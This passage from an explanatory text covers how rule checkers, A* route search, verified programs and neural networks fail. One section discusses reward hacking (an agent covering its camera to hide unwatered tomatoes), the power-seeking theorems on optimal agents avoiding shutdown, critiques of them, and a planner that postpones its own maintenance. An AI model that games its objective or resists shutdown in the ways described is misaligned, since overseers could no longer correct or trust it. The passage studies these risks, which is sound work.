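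The shortcut fails when rules can require something to be absent, as R1 does, or when experts declare some combinations impossible. The checker then has to search for a permissible input that triggers the conflict. In general this is as hard as deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Preece and colleagues describe the computation needed for the full checks as exponential, while the computation needed to compare pairs grows only with the square of the number of rules.

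Rules with variables, such as "if a van is taller than a bridge, the van must not use the road under it", are shorter to write but take more computation to check. When the lists of vans and bridges are finite, a checker can replace the rule with one copy for each pair of van and bridge. Twenty vans and 400 bridges give 8,000 copies, and a rule relating three things from a list of 100 gives a million.

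Some languages also let rules refer to new objects without limit. If every employee has a manager who is also an employee, the rules lead from Ann to her manager, then to that person's manager, and no finite list of copies of the rules is sure to be enough. Zhang and Luqi (1999) point out in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* that no algorithm can find all the inconsistencies and redundancies in an arbitrary rule base written in full first-order logic, which has variables, relations and functions such as "manager of". A search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but if there is none it may run forever.

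People who design rule languages have to trade off what rule authors can express against what a tool can check. For example, Preece and colleagues left certainty factors out of their definitions because the meaning of these factors was not defined well enough to analyse, so the analysis does not extend to MYCIN-style rule bases.

### Checking policies with logic solvers

A modern checker can pass the hard search to a logic solver, which either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. When part of an assignment already makes the formula false, the solver discards every combination containing that part and records the reason so that it can skip similar ones. The worst-case running time is still exponential, but solvers routinely handle formulas with many thousands of variables.

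For the boiler, the engineer can use a solver to check for conflicts, gaps and redundant rules. "No fault" and "operator present" can both be true, so the solver returns an example of the conflict. They can also both be false, so it returns an example of the gap. The solver finds no values that make "no fault and night shift" true while "no fault" is false, which proves that R3 is redundant for every possible input.

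The engineer has to choose carefully what to ask the solver. If she enters the three rules as logical statements and asks whether they are consistent, the solver will report that they are, because all three are true when the valve is faulty and nobody is there, a case in which none of the rules applies. Zhang and Luqi observe that rules can be consistent on their own but conflict given certain facts. They add that the legitimate facts usually change over time, so a rule base that is consistent this year may not be next year.

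Amazon's cloud service uses solvers to check access policies, the rules about who may read or change a customer's data. The policy language already resolves conflicts and gaps, since a rule that denies access overrides one that allows it, and a request that no rule mentions is refused. But a policy may still allow more than the customer wanted. To check for this, the tool translates the policy into a formula, and the solver searches for a request that the policy allows but a stated requirement forbids, such as a stranger's request to read a private file. The result is useful only if someone has written down that requirement.

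Decision tables, which banks and insurers use for rules about loans and claims, need the older checks for conflicts and gaps. If one row covers incomes below 20,000 and the next covers incomes above 20,000, an applicant who earns exactly 20,000 gets no decision. A widely used standard, Decision Model and Notation, lets an author declare that no two rows may match the same case, and software can test this. Researchers have also checked the written rules of TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, for conflicts and gaps.

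### What a clean check leaves open

Suppose the factory repairs its boiler rules by deleting R3, giving the operator's presence priority over R1, and adding a rule that shuts off the burner when the valve is faulty and nobody is there. Every case now has exactly one answer, so the rules pass the checker. They would also pass if a programmer swapped "open" and "do not open" throughout, because each case would still have exactly one answer.

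In *Consistency and Completeness of a Knowledge Base* (1986), van Soest classed such faults as "empirical problems", in which a rule is well formed and fits with the others but describes the world badly. He concluded that experts in the subject have to find most of them. Preece similarly says that any anomaly checker can analyse only the rules it receives, because it has no knowledge of the world to compare them with. For the boiler, somebody who understands steam has to decide whether R2 is sensible. An operator standing beside the valve is a reason to keep it shut, but she would be hurt more if the boiler burst.

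The checker also assumes that the inputs are correct. If the relief valve jams but its sensor sticks and keeps reporting "no fault", the rules will order the valve to open and the pressure will keep rising. The shut-off rule that the factory added for a faulty valve will not apply, because the program's facts don't include a fault.

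## How graph search works and how it fails

A rule base contains only the advice that people thought to write down, whereas a graph search program works out an answer from a description of the possible situations and the moves between them. People can use the same program for streets, chess or warehouse robots by changing the description.

On the depot's map each state is a junction, but a state can be something else, such as a position in chess. No move may have a negative cost, and there can be more than one goal state.

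A map has a start S, a goal G and two junctions between them, A and B. The drive from S to A takes 1 minute, and from A to G it takes 3. The drive from S to B takes 2 minutes, and from B to G it takes 3. The route through A takes 4 minutes in total, and the route through B takes 5.

### Dijkstra's algorithm and A*

Edsger Dijkstra published the basic method in 1959. His algorithm keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored, with the lowest cost found so far for reaching each one, written $g$. It repeatedly removes the state with the lowest $g$ and works out the cost of reaching that state's neighbours.

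On the small map, the algorithm starts at S and reaches A at cost 1 and B at cost 2. It explores A first and finds G at cost 4. It cannot stop yet, because B is still on the list at cost 2 and might lead to a lower-cost route. Exploring B gives a route to G at cost 5, which is worse than the first. Now G has the lowest $g$ on the list, so the algorithm stops and returns the route through A.

Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out in every direction, so a search for a route to the south of town also explores junctions to the north. A* reduces this waste with a heuristic, an estimate $h$ of the remaining cost from a state to the goal. It always explores the state with the lowest

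$$f = g + h.$$

For roads, a common heuristic is the straight-line distance to the goal divided by the highest speed limit on the map. According to Wikipedia's article on A*, the algorithm came out of the project to build Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own actions. Nils Nilsson proposed a method that used only the estimate $h$, and Bertram Raphael suggested adding the cost of the path so far. Peter Hart contributed the idea of an admissible heuristic, one that never overestimates the remaining cost. In *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* with an admissible heuristic returns a lowest-cost path.

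The choice of heuristic changes what happens on the small map:

| $h(A)$ | $h(B)$ | $f(A)$ | $f(B)$ | States explored, in order | Route returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | S, A, B, G | through A, cost 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | S, B, A, G | through A, cost 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | S, A, G | through A, cost 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 | S, B, G | through B, cost 5 |

With estimates of 0, A* behaves exactly like Dijkstra's algorithm. With $h(A) = 3$ and $h(B) = 1$, it explores B first and finds G at cost 5, but A is still unexplored with $f = 4$, so the search continues and finds the better route. When both estimates are exact, it never explores B.

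### Estimates that are too high

In the last row, A* returns the slower route. The drive from A to G takes 3 minutes, but the heuristic estimates 5. A therefore stays on the list with $f = 6$ while the search finds the 5-minute route to G through B and stops.

A programmer can easily make this mistake with a reasonable-looking estimate. Suppose the depot's heuristic assumes 50 kilometres an hour, a fair average for the town. It gives 12 minutes for a junction on the ring road that is 10 kilometres from the customer in a straight line. If the drive from there is 12 kilometres and the ring road allows 100 kilometres an hour, the van needs only about 7 minutes, and the search may reject the ring road without exploring it.

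The route looks right because every road on it exists and the van fits, but the driver arrives a few minutes later than she could have. The depot can find the fault by running Dijkstra's algorithm, which is slower but uses no estimates, on the same journeys and comparing the total travel times.

### Too many states

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Searching eight moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining $35^8$ lines of play, or about $2 \times 10^{12}$. A computer that examines a million lines a second needs 26 days. Searching one move further multiplies the work by 35, so it takes about two and a half years.

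The number of states in delivery planning grows in a similar way once the van carries more than one parcel, because each state must include which parcels the driver has delivered as well as where the van is. With 400 junctions and 20 parcels there are $400 \times 2^{20}$ states, about 419 million, and each further parcel doubles the number. A* also keeps the states it has reached in memory, so it often runs out of memory before time.

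A better heuristic can help surprisingly little. *How Good Is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) shows that in several standard planning problems, A* must explore a number of states that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even if the heuristic is never wrong by more than a small constant. A specialised program can solve some of these problems quickly.

One of Helmert and Röger's examples is Gripper, in which a robot with two hands carries balls from one room to another. Suppose there are 20 balls and the heuristic is always exactly one move too low. The robot can carry the balls in any order, so every set with an even number of balls could be the set already delivered partway through some best plan. There are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, such sets. In each of these states, $f$ is one less than the length of the best plan, and A* has to explore every state whose $f$ is below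 that length to rule out a shorter plan. A person sees at once that the balls are interchangeable and ignores which ones have been delivered. Helmert and Röger conclude that in many applications faster search will have to come from changes to parts of the algorithm other than the heuristic.

Developers can also trade some route quality for speed. *Faster Than Weighted A* (2008) describes a method from 1970 that multiplies the heuristic by a factor $w$ of at least 1, so that $f = g + w \cdot h$. This deliberate overestimate often finds a route sooner, and if $h$ is admissible, the route costs at most $w$ times the best one, so the depot's maximum loss is known in advance. On the small map, with $h(A) = 3$, $h(B) = 1$ and $w = 2$, the search returns the route through B, which costs 5 instead of 4 and is within the factor of 2.

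If a search runs out of time or memory and returns no route, the dispatcher can see this and choose one herself. For a vehicle already moving, a late answer can be dangerous, so developers often make the program return the best route found by the deadline. Unless the program also reports that it stopped early, nobody can tell such a route from an optimal one.

### Stopping before the end

A chess program cannot search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it has reached. A simple scoring method adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop worth 3. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) showed that the interaction between this scoring and the stopping rule causes unpredictable errors, which he called the horizon effect.

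ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* reproduces an example from a doctoral thesis in which any human player can see that Black's pawns will capture a white bishop. A program playing White can miss this if it looks only three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's move). Suppose White pushes a pawn to attack the black queen, the queen takes the pawn, and White moves again. The search stops there, with the bishop still on the board, so the program counts only the loss of the pawn. It prefers this to losing the bishop and gives up the pawn. Black's pawns will still capture the bishop, so White loses both.

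Searching deeper lets the program detect this loss, but a longer series of delaying moves can push another loss past the new limit. A route planner can fail in the same way if it plans only the next ten minutes in detail and estimates the rest by straight-line distance. It can direct a van to the riverbank opposite the customer, with the nearest bridge far behind. Neither program gives a warning, because the chess program still scores every position and the planner still produces a route.

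### A map that does not match the streets

Suppose the road from A to G has closed and nobody has updated the map. A* returns the 4-minute route through A, which is the fastest on the map. The driver gets to A, finds the road closed, returns to S and goes through B. Her trip takes 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 minutes. It would have taken 5 if A had not been on the map. A better heuristic or search algorithm would not help, because the error is in the map.

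In *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017), Lin, Kuehl and colleagues analysed 158 detailed news reports of catastrophic incidents involving satellite navigation. They found that missing information about road characteristics contributed to more than 24 per cent of the incidents. A map may correctly show that a road connects two places but omit facts that make the road unsafe for a particular car on a particular day. Lin and colleagues recommend, among other things, that navigation software take account of the weather.

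Map data seems to have mattered more in the deadly incidents. Literary Hub's *On Death by GPS and the Search for a Safer Navigation System* says the same study found that incorrect or missing data caused more than half of them. One kind of error is a ferry line stored as a road. News reports over-represent strange and fatal accidents, and nobody counted the journeys that ended safely, so the study can suggest what goes wrong but not how often.

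A person can sometimes tell that a map is wrong by looking at the road. A driver in daylight will see that the road ends at a river, but at night in heavy rain she may not, and the navigation system's voice sounds the same whether or not the road exists.

Users can also enter the wrong goal. *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"*, on heise online, mentions a couple bound for Denmark who typed Puttgarten, on the island of Rügen, instead of Puttgarden, on Fehmarn, and followed the software's route there.

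### The wrong objective

An objective can also be wrong when the start, the goal and the map are all right, and a better search can then produce a worse result. The depot's program minimises driving time. Suppose its map includes a road through a hospital's ambulance bay, and the route through the bay takes 14 minutes, while the ring road takes 18. An early version of the program searches only main roads, to save computing time, and returns the ring road. The depot then buys a faster computer and searches the whole map, and the vans start driving through the ambulance bay.

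The route using the ambulance bay was always the best one under the depot's objective, and the weaker search missed it by luck. Anything the objective leaves out carries no penalty, so the program will return a route with any amount of it to save a single second. Correcting for one bad route still allows the search to return another. If the depot bans the ambulance bay, the next-best route may take 15 minutes and pass a school gate just as the children come out.

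This failure is hard to notice from inside the depot, because the vans arrive early and the one quantity the depot measures improves. The failure harms the ambulance crews, who have never heard of the program.

Objectives go wrong in the same way for programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent (the program that chooses the moves) that was rewarded according to how few unwatered tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. He also quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

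Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would follow an instruction so literally. He asked GPT-4o whether it would adopt Russell's plan, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an agent would do, but Thorstad's underlying point is sensible. He accepts that people can easily make large mistakes when they have to write the objective as a formula and build it into the program, which is the only way to give a graph search program its objective.

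### Do optimal plans tend to seek power?

The ambulance bay is specific to one map. Some researchers argue that certain side effects are much more general, because money, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument mathematically.

They work with Markov decision processes, which extend the graphs described above. The sets of states and moves are finite, but a move may have a random result, and the agent collects a reward each time it is in a state. The solution is a policy, which gives a move for every state, rather than a path to a goal. A policy is optimal if no other earns more reward over an unlimited future. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When it is near 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as those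 in the present.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most reward that any policy can earn from state $s$ when the rewards are $R$. Then

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over the reward functions under consideration. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

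Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay in the "off" state, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can choose either of two states and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" refers to the ways of rearranging a function's rewards among states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states (off, room 1 or room 2) and stay there for ever. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and only two of them give "off" the 3. In the other four, the optimal policy avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues prove that when one set of options contains a copy of another, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set or favour neither. One version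 of the result holds for every discount rate but needs symmetries that few environments have. Another applies far more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. For most reward functions, such agents therefore avoid a shutdown state they can never leave, provided they could settle somewhere else.

Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with the usual scoring removed. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in one final state, but a living player can still reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters in a small example. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death optimal for Pac-Man.

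None of this is true by definition. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

### Objections to the theorem

Turner and colleagues note that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, whereas most real tasks are partly observable and learned policies are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

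Turner later became much more critical of the work. In May 2023 he added a note to an earlier post about it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the work correct in its narrow claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. A reward adjusts a neural network's weights, and the resulting network need not be a program that maximises reward. The objection applies much less to a planner that actually computes the best policy for a written objective.

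Another difficulty is that designers do not choose rewards by shuffling them, as Turner and colleagues concede. Thorstad presses this objection with his own values, which are 1 for helping an old lady across the street and −100 for robbing her. Being able to swap those numbers on paper does not make it likely that he could have had the opposite values.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial answer for systems that learn. If an agent is never shut down during training, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state outside the training data changes nothing the agent experienced, so training cannot rule out the version that avoids shutdown. This makes the shuffling less artificial, but the result depends on their assumptions about how agents learn and does not show that both versions are equally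 likely.

Thorstad's most telling objection is that the result depends on how the modeller defines the states. If the modeller replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, his name for a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going in. Even with only three "off" states and two rooms, each with a different reward, an "off" state is best in three-fifths of the possible arrangements. One might reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all the "off" states alike, but then counting states is a poor guide to shutdown in the original model too.

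Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees some truth in the idea that power helps with many goals, but thinks its predictive value is limited. Often none of an agent's options gives clearly more power than the others, so we can't use the idea to predict which one the agent will choose. He expects the idea to be more informative about agents with a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

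The behaviour of an ordinary search program depends largely on what its model includes. The depot's route planner has states for junctions but none for being switched off, so it cannot plan to avoid shutdown. Suppose the depot extends the planner to schedule the planner's own maintenance, during which no vans can be sent out. Every minute of maintenance then adds to delivery times, and if the objective counts only delivery times, the optimal schedule postpones maintenance forever.

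## What can be proved about a search program

If we take the map and the objective as given, we can prove that A* returns an optimal path, and the proof is short enough to follow on the small map from S to G. No proof about a search program can make up for a road closure missing from the map or a badly chosen objective.

### Why A* returns a cheapest path

Let $C$ be the cost of the cheapest path from the start to the goal, and pick one path with that cost. On the small map, $C = 4$ and the path runs through A. The proof depends on the claim that, until A* finishes, some state on this path is on the list of states waiting to be explored and has an $f$ no greater than $C$.

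At the beginning the claim holds because the start itself is on the list. Later on, go along the cheapest path from the start and stop at the first state that A* has not yet explored at its lowest possible cost. Call this state $n$. A* has explored the state just before $n$ at its lowest cost, and at that moment it worked out the cost of going on to $n$. No other way of reaching $n$ can cost less, since it would make the whole path cheaper too. So $n$ is on the list and $g(n)$ is exactly the lowest cost of reaching it. Because the heuristic is admissible, $h(n)$ is at most the remaining cost, so

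$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n) \le g(n) + (\text{remaining cost from } n) = C.$$

Suppose A* has found a worse route to the goal, with cost $D > C$. The estimate at the goal is 0, so the goal is on the list with $f = D$. A* always takes the state with the lowest $f$, and $n$ is also on the list with an $f$ of at most $C$, so A* will not take the goal yet. It can take the goal only after finding a route of cost $C$.

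If the heuristic overestimates, the inequality can fail. On the small map, the estimate $h(A) = 5$ made $f(A) = 6$, which is more than $C$, so A* took G at cost 5.

We can also prove that A* finishes on a finite map if no cost is negative. It puts a state back on the list only when it finds a cheaper path to it. Such a path never goes round a loop, and a finite map has only finitely many paths without loops. If there is no route, the list runs empty once A* has explored every state it can reach, and the program correctly reports that none exists.

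### What the proof assumes

The argument needs five assumptions:

- The map is finite, and its costs are never negative and do not change during the search.
- The heuristic is admissible, is never negative, and is 0 at the goal.
- The program stops when it takes the goal off the list, and not when it first finds a route there.
- If the program finds a cheaper way to a state it has already explored, it puts that state back on the list.
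- The arithmetic is exact.

Programmers break several of these without noticing. The depot's rush-hour rule, for example, makes a cost depend on the time. Suppose a stretch of the ring road takes 20 minutes for a van that enters before nine and 5 minutes for one that enters later. A van that enters at 8.58 reaches the far end at 9.18, but one that enters at 9.01 gets there at 9.06. A* keeps only the quickest route to each junction, so it discards the 9.01 route, which gets to the far end sooner.

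The rule about putting states back is also easy to leave out, because it looks like wasted work. Suppose the drive from S to X takes 1 minute, from X to Y 1 minute, from S straight to Y 3 minutes, and from Y to G 3 minutes. The fastest route goes through X and Y and takes 5 minutes. With the admissible estimates $h(X) = 4$ and $h(Y) = 0$, A* explores Y first, having reached it in 3 minutes, and finds a 6-minute route to G. Then it explores X and finds a 2-minute route to Y. A program that ignores this because it has already explored Y will return the 6-minute route.

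A programmer can safely leave the rule out if the heuristic is consistent, meaning that driving along a road never lowers the estimate by more than the time the drive takes. The straight-line estimate based on the highest speed limit is consistent, but an estimate combined from several sources may not be.

### From the algorithm to the code

Binary search is a much simpler algorithm than A*. To find an entry in a sorted list, it checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. Jon Bentley proved a binary search program correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program had a bug that had gone undetected for two decades. Bloch had written the same bug into Java's standard library, where it went unnoticed for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program.

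The bug is in the line that finds the middle position by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. Java stores these numbers in 32 bits, so they cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the search has narrowed to positions 1,200,000,000 to 1,500,000,000, the sum should be 2,700,000,000, but it overflows to −1,594,967,296. Half of that is still negative, so it is not a valid position and the program crashes. In C the result is unpredictable. The bug can appear only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which nobody had in the 1980s. Adding half the difference between the two positions to the lower one fixes it, because no intermediate result is then larger than the higher position. Bloch's first repair for C was not guaranteed to work under the language standard, and he corrected it in 2008.

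According to *a survey of binary search*, programmers have argued since then over whether the bug is in the algorithm or in the integer type. Bentley proved the algorithm correct for whole numbers of any size, but the program used 32-bit integers, so his proof did not apply to it. Bloch concluded that programmers must test as well as prove. That is sensible advice, but testing had also missed the bug, because nobody tried a long enough list. A proof that accounted for the 32-bit limit would have failed at the faulty line and exposed the bug.

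Route planners can overflow in a similar way. Programmers often store "no route found yet" as the largest 32-bit signed integer. If the program then adds a 5-minute road to it, the total becomes −2,147,483,644, which the program treats as the fastest route.

### Search programs with machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof someone writes in it. *Smuggling a Little Bit of Coq Inside a CAD Development Context* (Krustev, 2020) describes how a company that makes electrical design software used a proof assistant called Coq to write a proof about A*. The specification took 173 lines and the proof 203, and the resulting program had 39 lines. The company proved that any path the program returns is valid, but did not prove that the path has the lowest total weight. Krustev presents this as a deliberate trade-off, to spend effort only on what matters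 most for the product.

Coq can generate program code from a verified definition, but not in the language the company used, so the developers copied the code over by hand and made small changes. The proof does not cover the edited version. Over a couple of years of testing, the company recorded more than 700 issues in the product, and none concerned A*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the function is 39 lines in a module of 108,000. If the 700 issues were spread evenly over the module, 39 lines would contain about a quarter of one issue. A* is harder to write than most code, so the expected number is probably higher, but a tester would also be unlikely to notice a path slightly longer than necessary.

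A far larger effort is *IsaGraphLib* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues, 2026), a library of about 300,000 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that covers most of the standard graph problems. It includes a proof that Dijkstra's algorithm terminates and that the paths it returns are correct and as short as possible. The part specific to Dijkstra takes 2,865 lines and uses 14 invariants, which are statements that stay true on every turn of a loop. The claim that some state on the cheapest path is always waiting is an invariant of the same kind. The pencil-and-paper argument needs only that one because a human reader fills in the rest. So far the Dijkstra proof is only in a development branch, and the library does not list A*.

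Verified programs used to be slow, partly because programs that never change data in place are easier to reason about. Abdulaziz and colleagues found that changing data in place made breadth-first search, a simpler method that ignores edge weights, about 100 to 10,000 times faster. Their fast version of Dijkstra's algorithm came within a factor of 10 of the speed of the best ordinary library, though in some cases only on large graphs. For more complicated algorithms, the gap was sometimes a factor of 100.

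The guarantee for the fast version is narrower than the one for the algorithm. Abdulaziz and colleagues proved that if the fast program finishes without an error, its answer is right, but not that it always finishes. In their tests they also generated code that uses 32-bit numbers, as Bentley's program did. In the same tests, an older verified program for a different problem, finding the maximum flow through a network, failed on larger graphs because a number overflowed while it was building its tables.

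Language models can now write many such proofs. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) found this with 37 algorithms in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, though a person still had to approve each specification.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

If a search program returns extra information with its route, called a certificate, a small separate checker can use it to confirm that the route is correct, without any proof about the program itself. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) verified checkers of this kind for three graph problems, including shortest paths, in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*.

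For shortest paths, the certificate is mainly a label for every state, giving its distance from the start. On the small map, the labels are 0 for S, 1 for A, 2 for B and 4 for G. For each road, the checker compares the label at the end with the label at the beginning plus the road's length.

| Road | Label at beginning + cost | Label at end |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| S to B | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
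| A to G | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 |
| B to G | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 |

The checker confirms that the label at the end of each road is no greater than the label at its start plus the road's cost. Labels therefore rise along any route by at most the cost of that route, so no route from S, labelled 0, to G, labelled 4, can cost less than 4. The checker also confirms that every state except S has at least one road into it for which the label equals the sum. Following those roads back from G leads through A to S, which gives a route that costs exactly 4.

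If the search program had wrongly returned 5 for G, the road from A would fail the comparison, since 5 is more than 1 + 3. If it had returned 3, no road into G would match that distance exactly. Checking a map with 1,000 roads takes about 1,000 additions and comparisons, however the search program found its answer.

These checks can accept wrong distances when some roads take no time. Suppose the only way to X is a 10-minute road from S, and roads that take no time lead from X to Y and from Y back to X. If the program labels both X and Y 7, each label matches the other exactly and neither exceeds its sum, yet the true distance is 10. Alkassar and colleagues therefore require a second label, the number of roads from the start, which must go up by one along each matching road. The second labels of X and Y cannot each be one more than the other, so the check rejects the false distances.

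The checker can have bugs as well. LEDA, a widely used library of graph algorithms, came with checkers, and one of the researchers, Kurt Mehlhorn, used to argue that they were simple enough to assume correct. One checker tests matchings, which pair up states so that an edge joins each pair and no state is in two pairs. It fits on one page, while the algorithm and its description take up 15. When the researchers set out to verify the checker, they found that it never tested whether the pairs were joined by edges of the graph.

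The shortest-path checker avoids overflow by limiting the size of the numbers. Distances go up to 2,147,483,647 and road costs up to 65,535. The program adds a distance and a road cost in a format that holds numbers up to 4,294,967,295, so the sum always fits.

A user can rely on a route that the checker accepts for that map, but if the checker rejects the answer, she has no route. To deal with this, Abdulaziz and colleagues use a fast unverified program to produce an answer with a certificate, a verified checker to test it, and a slower verified program to take over if the checker rejects it. They built this for two problems, including finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. In tests on that problem, certifying and checking raised the total running time to at most 3.69 times that of the unverified program alone. This would hardly matter for an ordinary route, but it could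 for a program with a tight deadline.

### Plans, and certificates that there is none

A planning program returns a list of actions, and a plan validator checks it by carrying out the actions in order on the model. It confirms that each action is allowed at that point and that the last one leads to the goal. The robot that carries 20 balls to another room, two at a time, needs 40 actions to pick up and put down the balls, 10 trips with balls and 9 trips back, so the shortest plan has 59 actions. The validator checks only those 59 actions, however many states A* explored to find them.

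The validator does not show that a plan is the shortest. For the robot, counting is enough, because any plan must contain at least those 59 actions. Most problems have no such count, so we have to rule out shorter plans another way.

A "no" is generally harder to certify than a "yes". Castanho and Pereira (2022), in *Auto-active Verification of Graph Algorithms, Written in OCaml*, changed a function that detects cycles in a graph so that it returns the cycle as a list, and they verified a small checker that confirms the list is a cycle. The checker cannot confirm a report that there is no cycle, because there is no list to check.

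A certificate that no route exists on a map is a set of junctions that contains the start but not the goal and has no road leading out of it. A checker can verify this by looking at every road, without searching. Alkassar and colleagues describe the same idea for showing that a graph is not connected.

A planning problem usually has too many states to list, so a certificate that no plan exists has to describe a set of states instead. Suppose a warehouse robot must fetch a pallet from behind a locked door, and the only key is also behind the door. The statement "the door is locked, the key is behind it and the robot is outside" is true at the start. No action can make it false, since the robot needs the key to open the door and has to go through the door to get the key. The statement is false in every goal state, because the robot must have been inside to fetch the pallet. A checker has to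 confirm these three facts, testing the second against each kind of action, and the number of other boxes in the warehouse does not matter. Not every impossible problem has such a short description, and in the worst case the certificate may be as long as the search it replaces.

A certificate of this kind matters more than a validator in one respect. A dispatcher can discover that a plan is bad by trying it, but she has no plan to test if a faulty program wrongly reports that none exists.

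### The Remote Agent in space

NASA's Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1 in May 1999. One part of it searched for plans and another, the Executive, carried them out by running many tasks at once. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how NASA researchers had used model checking to examine part of the Executive two years earlier. A model checker is a graph search program that treats every possible condition of another program as a state and every step as a move, and searches all the states for one that breaks a requirement.

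The researchers spent about twelve person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and another week checking it. Each run explored up to 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. They found five errors, which the developers thought testing would probably have missed. One was in a task that checked for new events and, if there were none, went to sleep until an event woke it. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the task went to sleep anyway and the event did not wake it. The researchers suggested making the check and the sleep a single uninterruptible step.

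In flight, the Remote Agent worked for most of a day and met 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives before the Executive stopped. Two of the Executive's tasks were each waiting for an event that only the other could produce, because one had gone to sleep just after an event arrived. The same error as in 1997 had occurred in a different part of the code. More than 300 hours of testing the whole system on the ground had not triggered it, because it required very unlikely timing.

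The 1997 work did not cover the faulty code, which the developers wrote after that work ended. Havelund and colleagues add that they were evaluating model checking, not validating the Remote Agent. For the code they did check, they built a simplified model by hand without proving that it kept all the code's errors, and they limited the number of tasks. The errors they found were real, but if they had found none, that result would have applied only to the model.

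After the failure, a NASA group picked out 700 suspicious lines without being told where the error was, modelled them and found the deadlock over a weekend. Members of the group recognised the pattern from 1997, which helped. They had to guess where to look, so the exercise doesn't show that model checking would have found the error if applied to the whole program.

The mission's engineers had meanwhile found the cause from the spacecraft's data within a day and written a correction. They decided not to send it because they had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. That Friday the Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run with the error still in its code.

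## How neural networks fail

NASA's engineers could trace the Remote Agent's deadlock to a step that someone had written. A neural network's wrong answer usually can't be traced to such a step, because a training program set the weights. The cause may be the data, the input, the score used for training or an attempt to repair an earlier fault.

### How training sets the weights

A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, passes on zero if the total is negative. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program feeds examples through the network, measures the error, and works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. Then it moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

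Suppose a network has one weight, $w$, and predicts that a trip takes $w$ minutes per kilometre. A 3-kilometre trip took 6 minutes. With $w = 1$ the network predicts 3 minutes, and the squared error is $(3w - 6)^2 = 9$. The slope of this error is $2 \times 3 \times (3 - 6) = -18$, so increasing $w$ reduces the error. If the program subtracts 0.05 times the slope from $w$, $w$ becomes 1.9. The prediction is now 5.7 minutes and the squared error is 0.09.

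Developers train language models, which are networks that produce text, in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it further using examples of good answers or a reward for answers that score well.

In both stages, training adjusts the weights to improve the measured result, which is the program's only information about what the engineers want. If the depot's drivers pass a particular café at eleven each morning, a network trained on their routes will tend to send vans past it too. Nobody asked for this, and it is hard to notice because the route looks like any other.

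### Unfamiliar inputs and shortcuts

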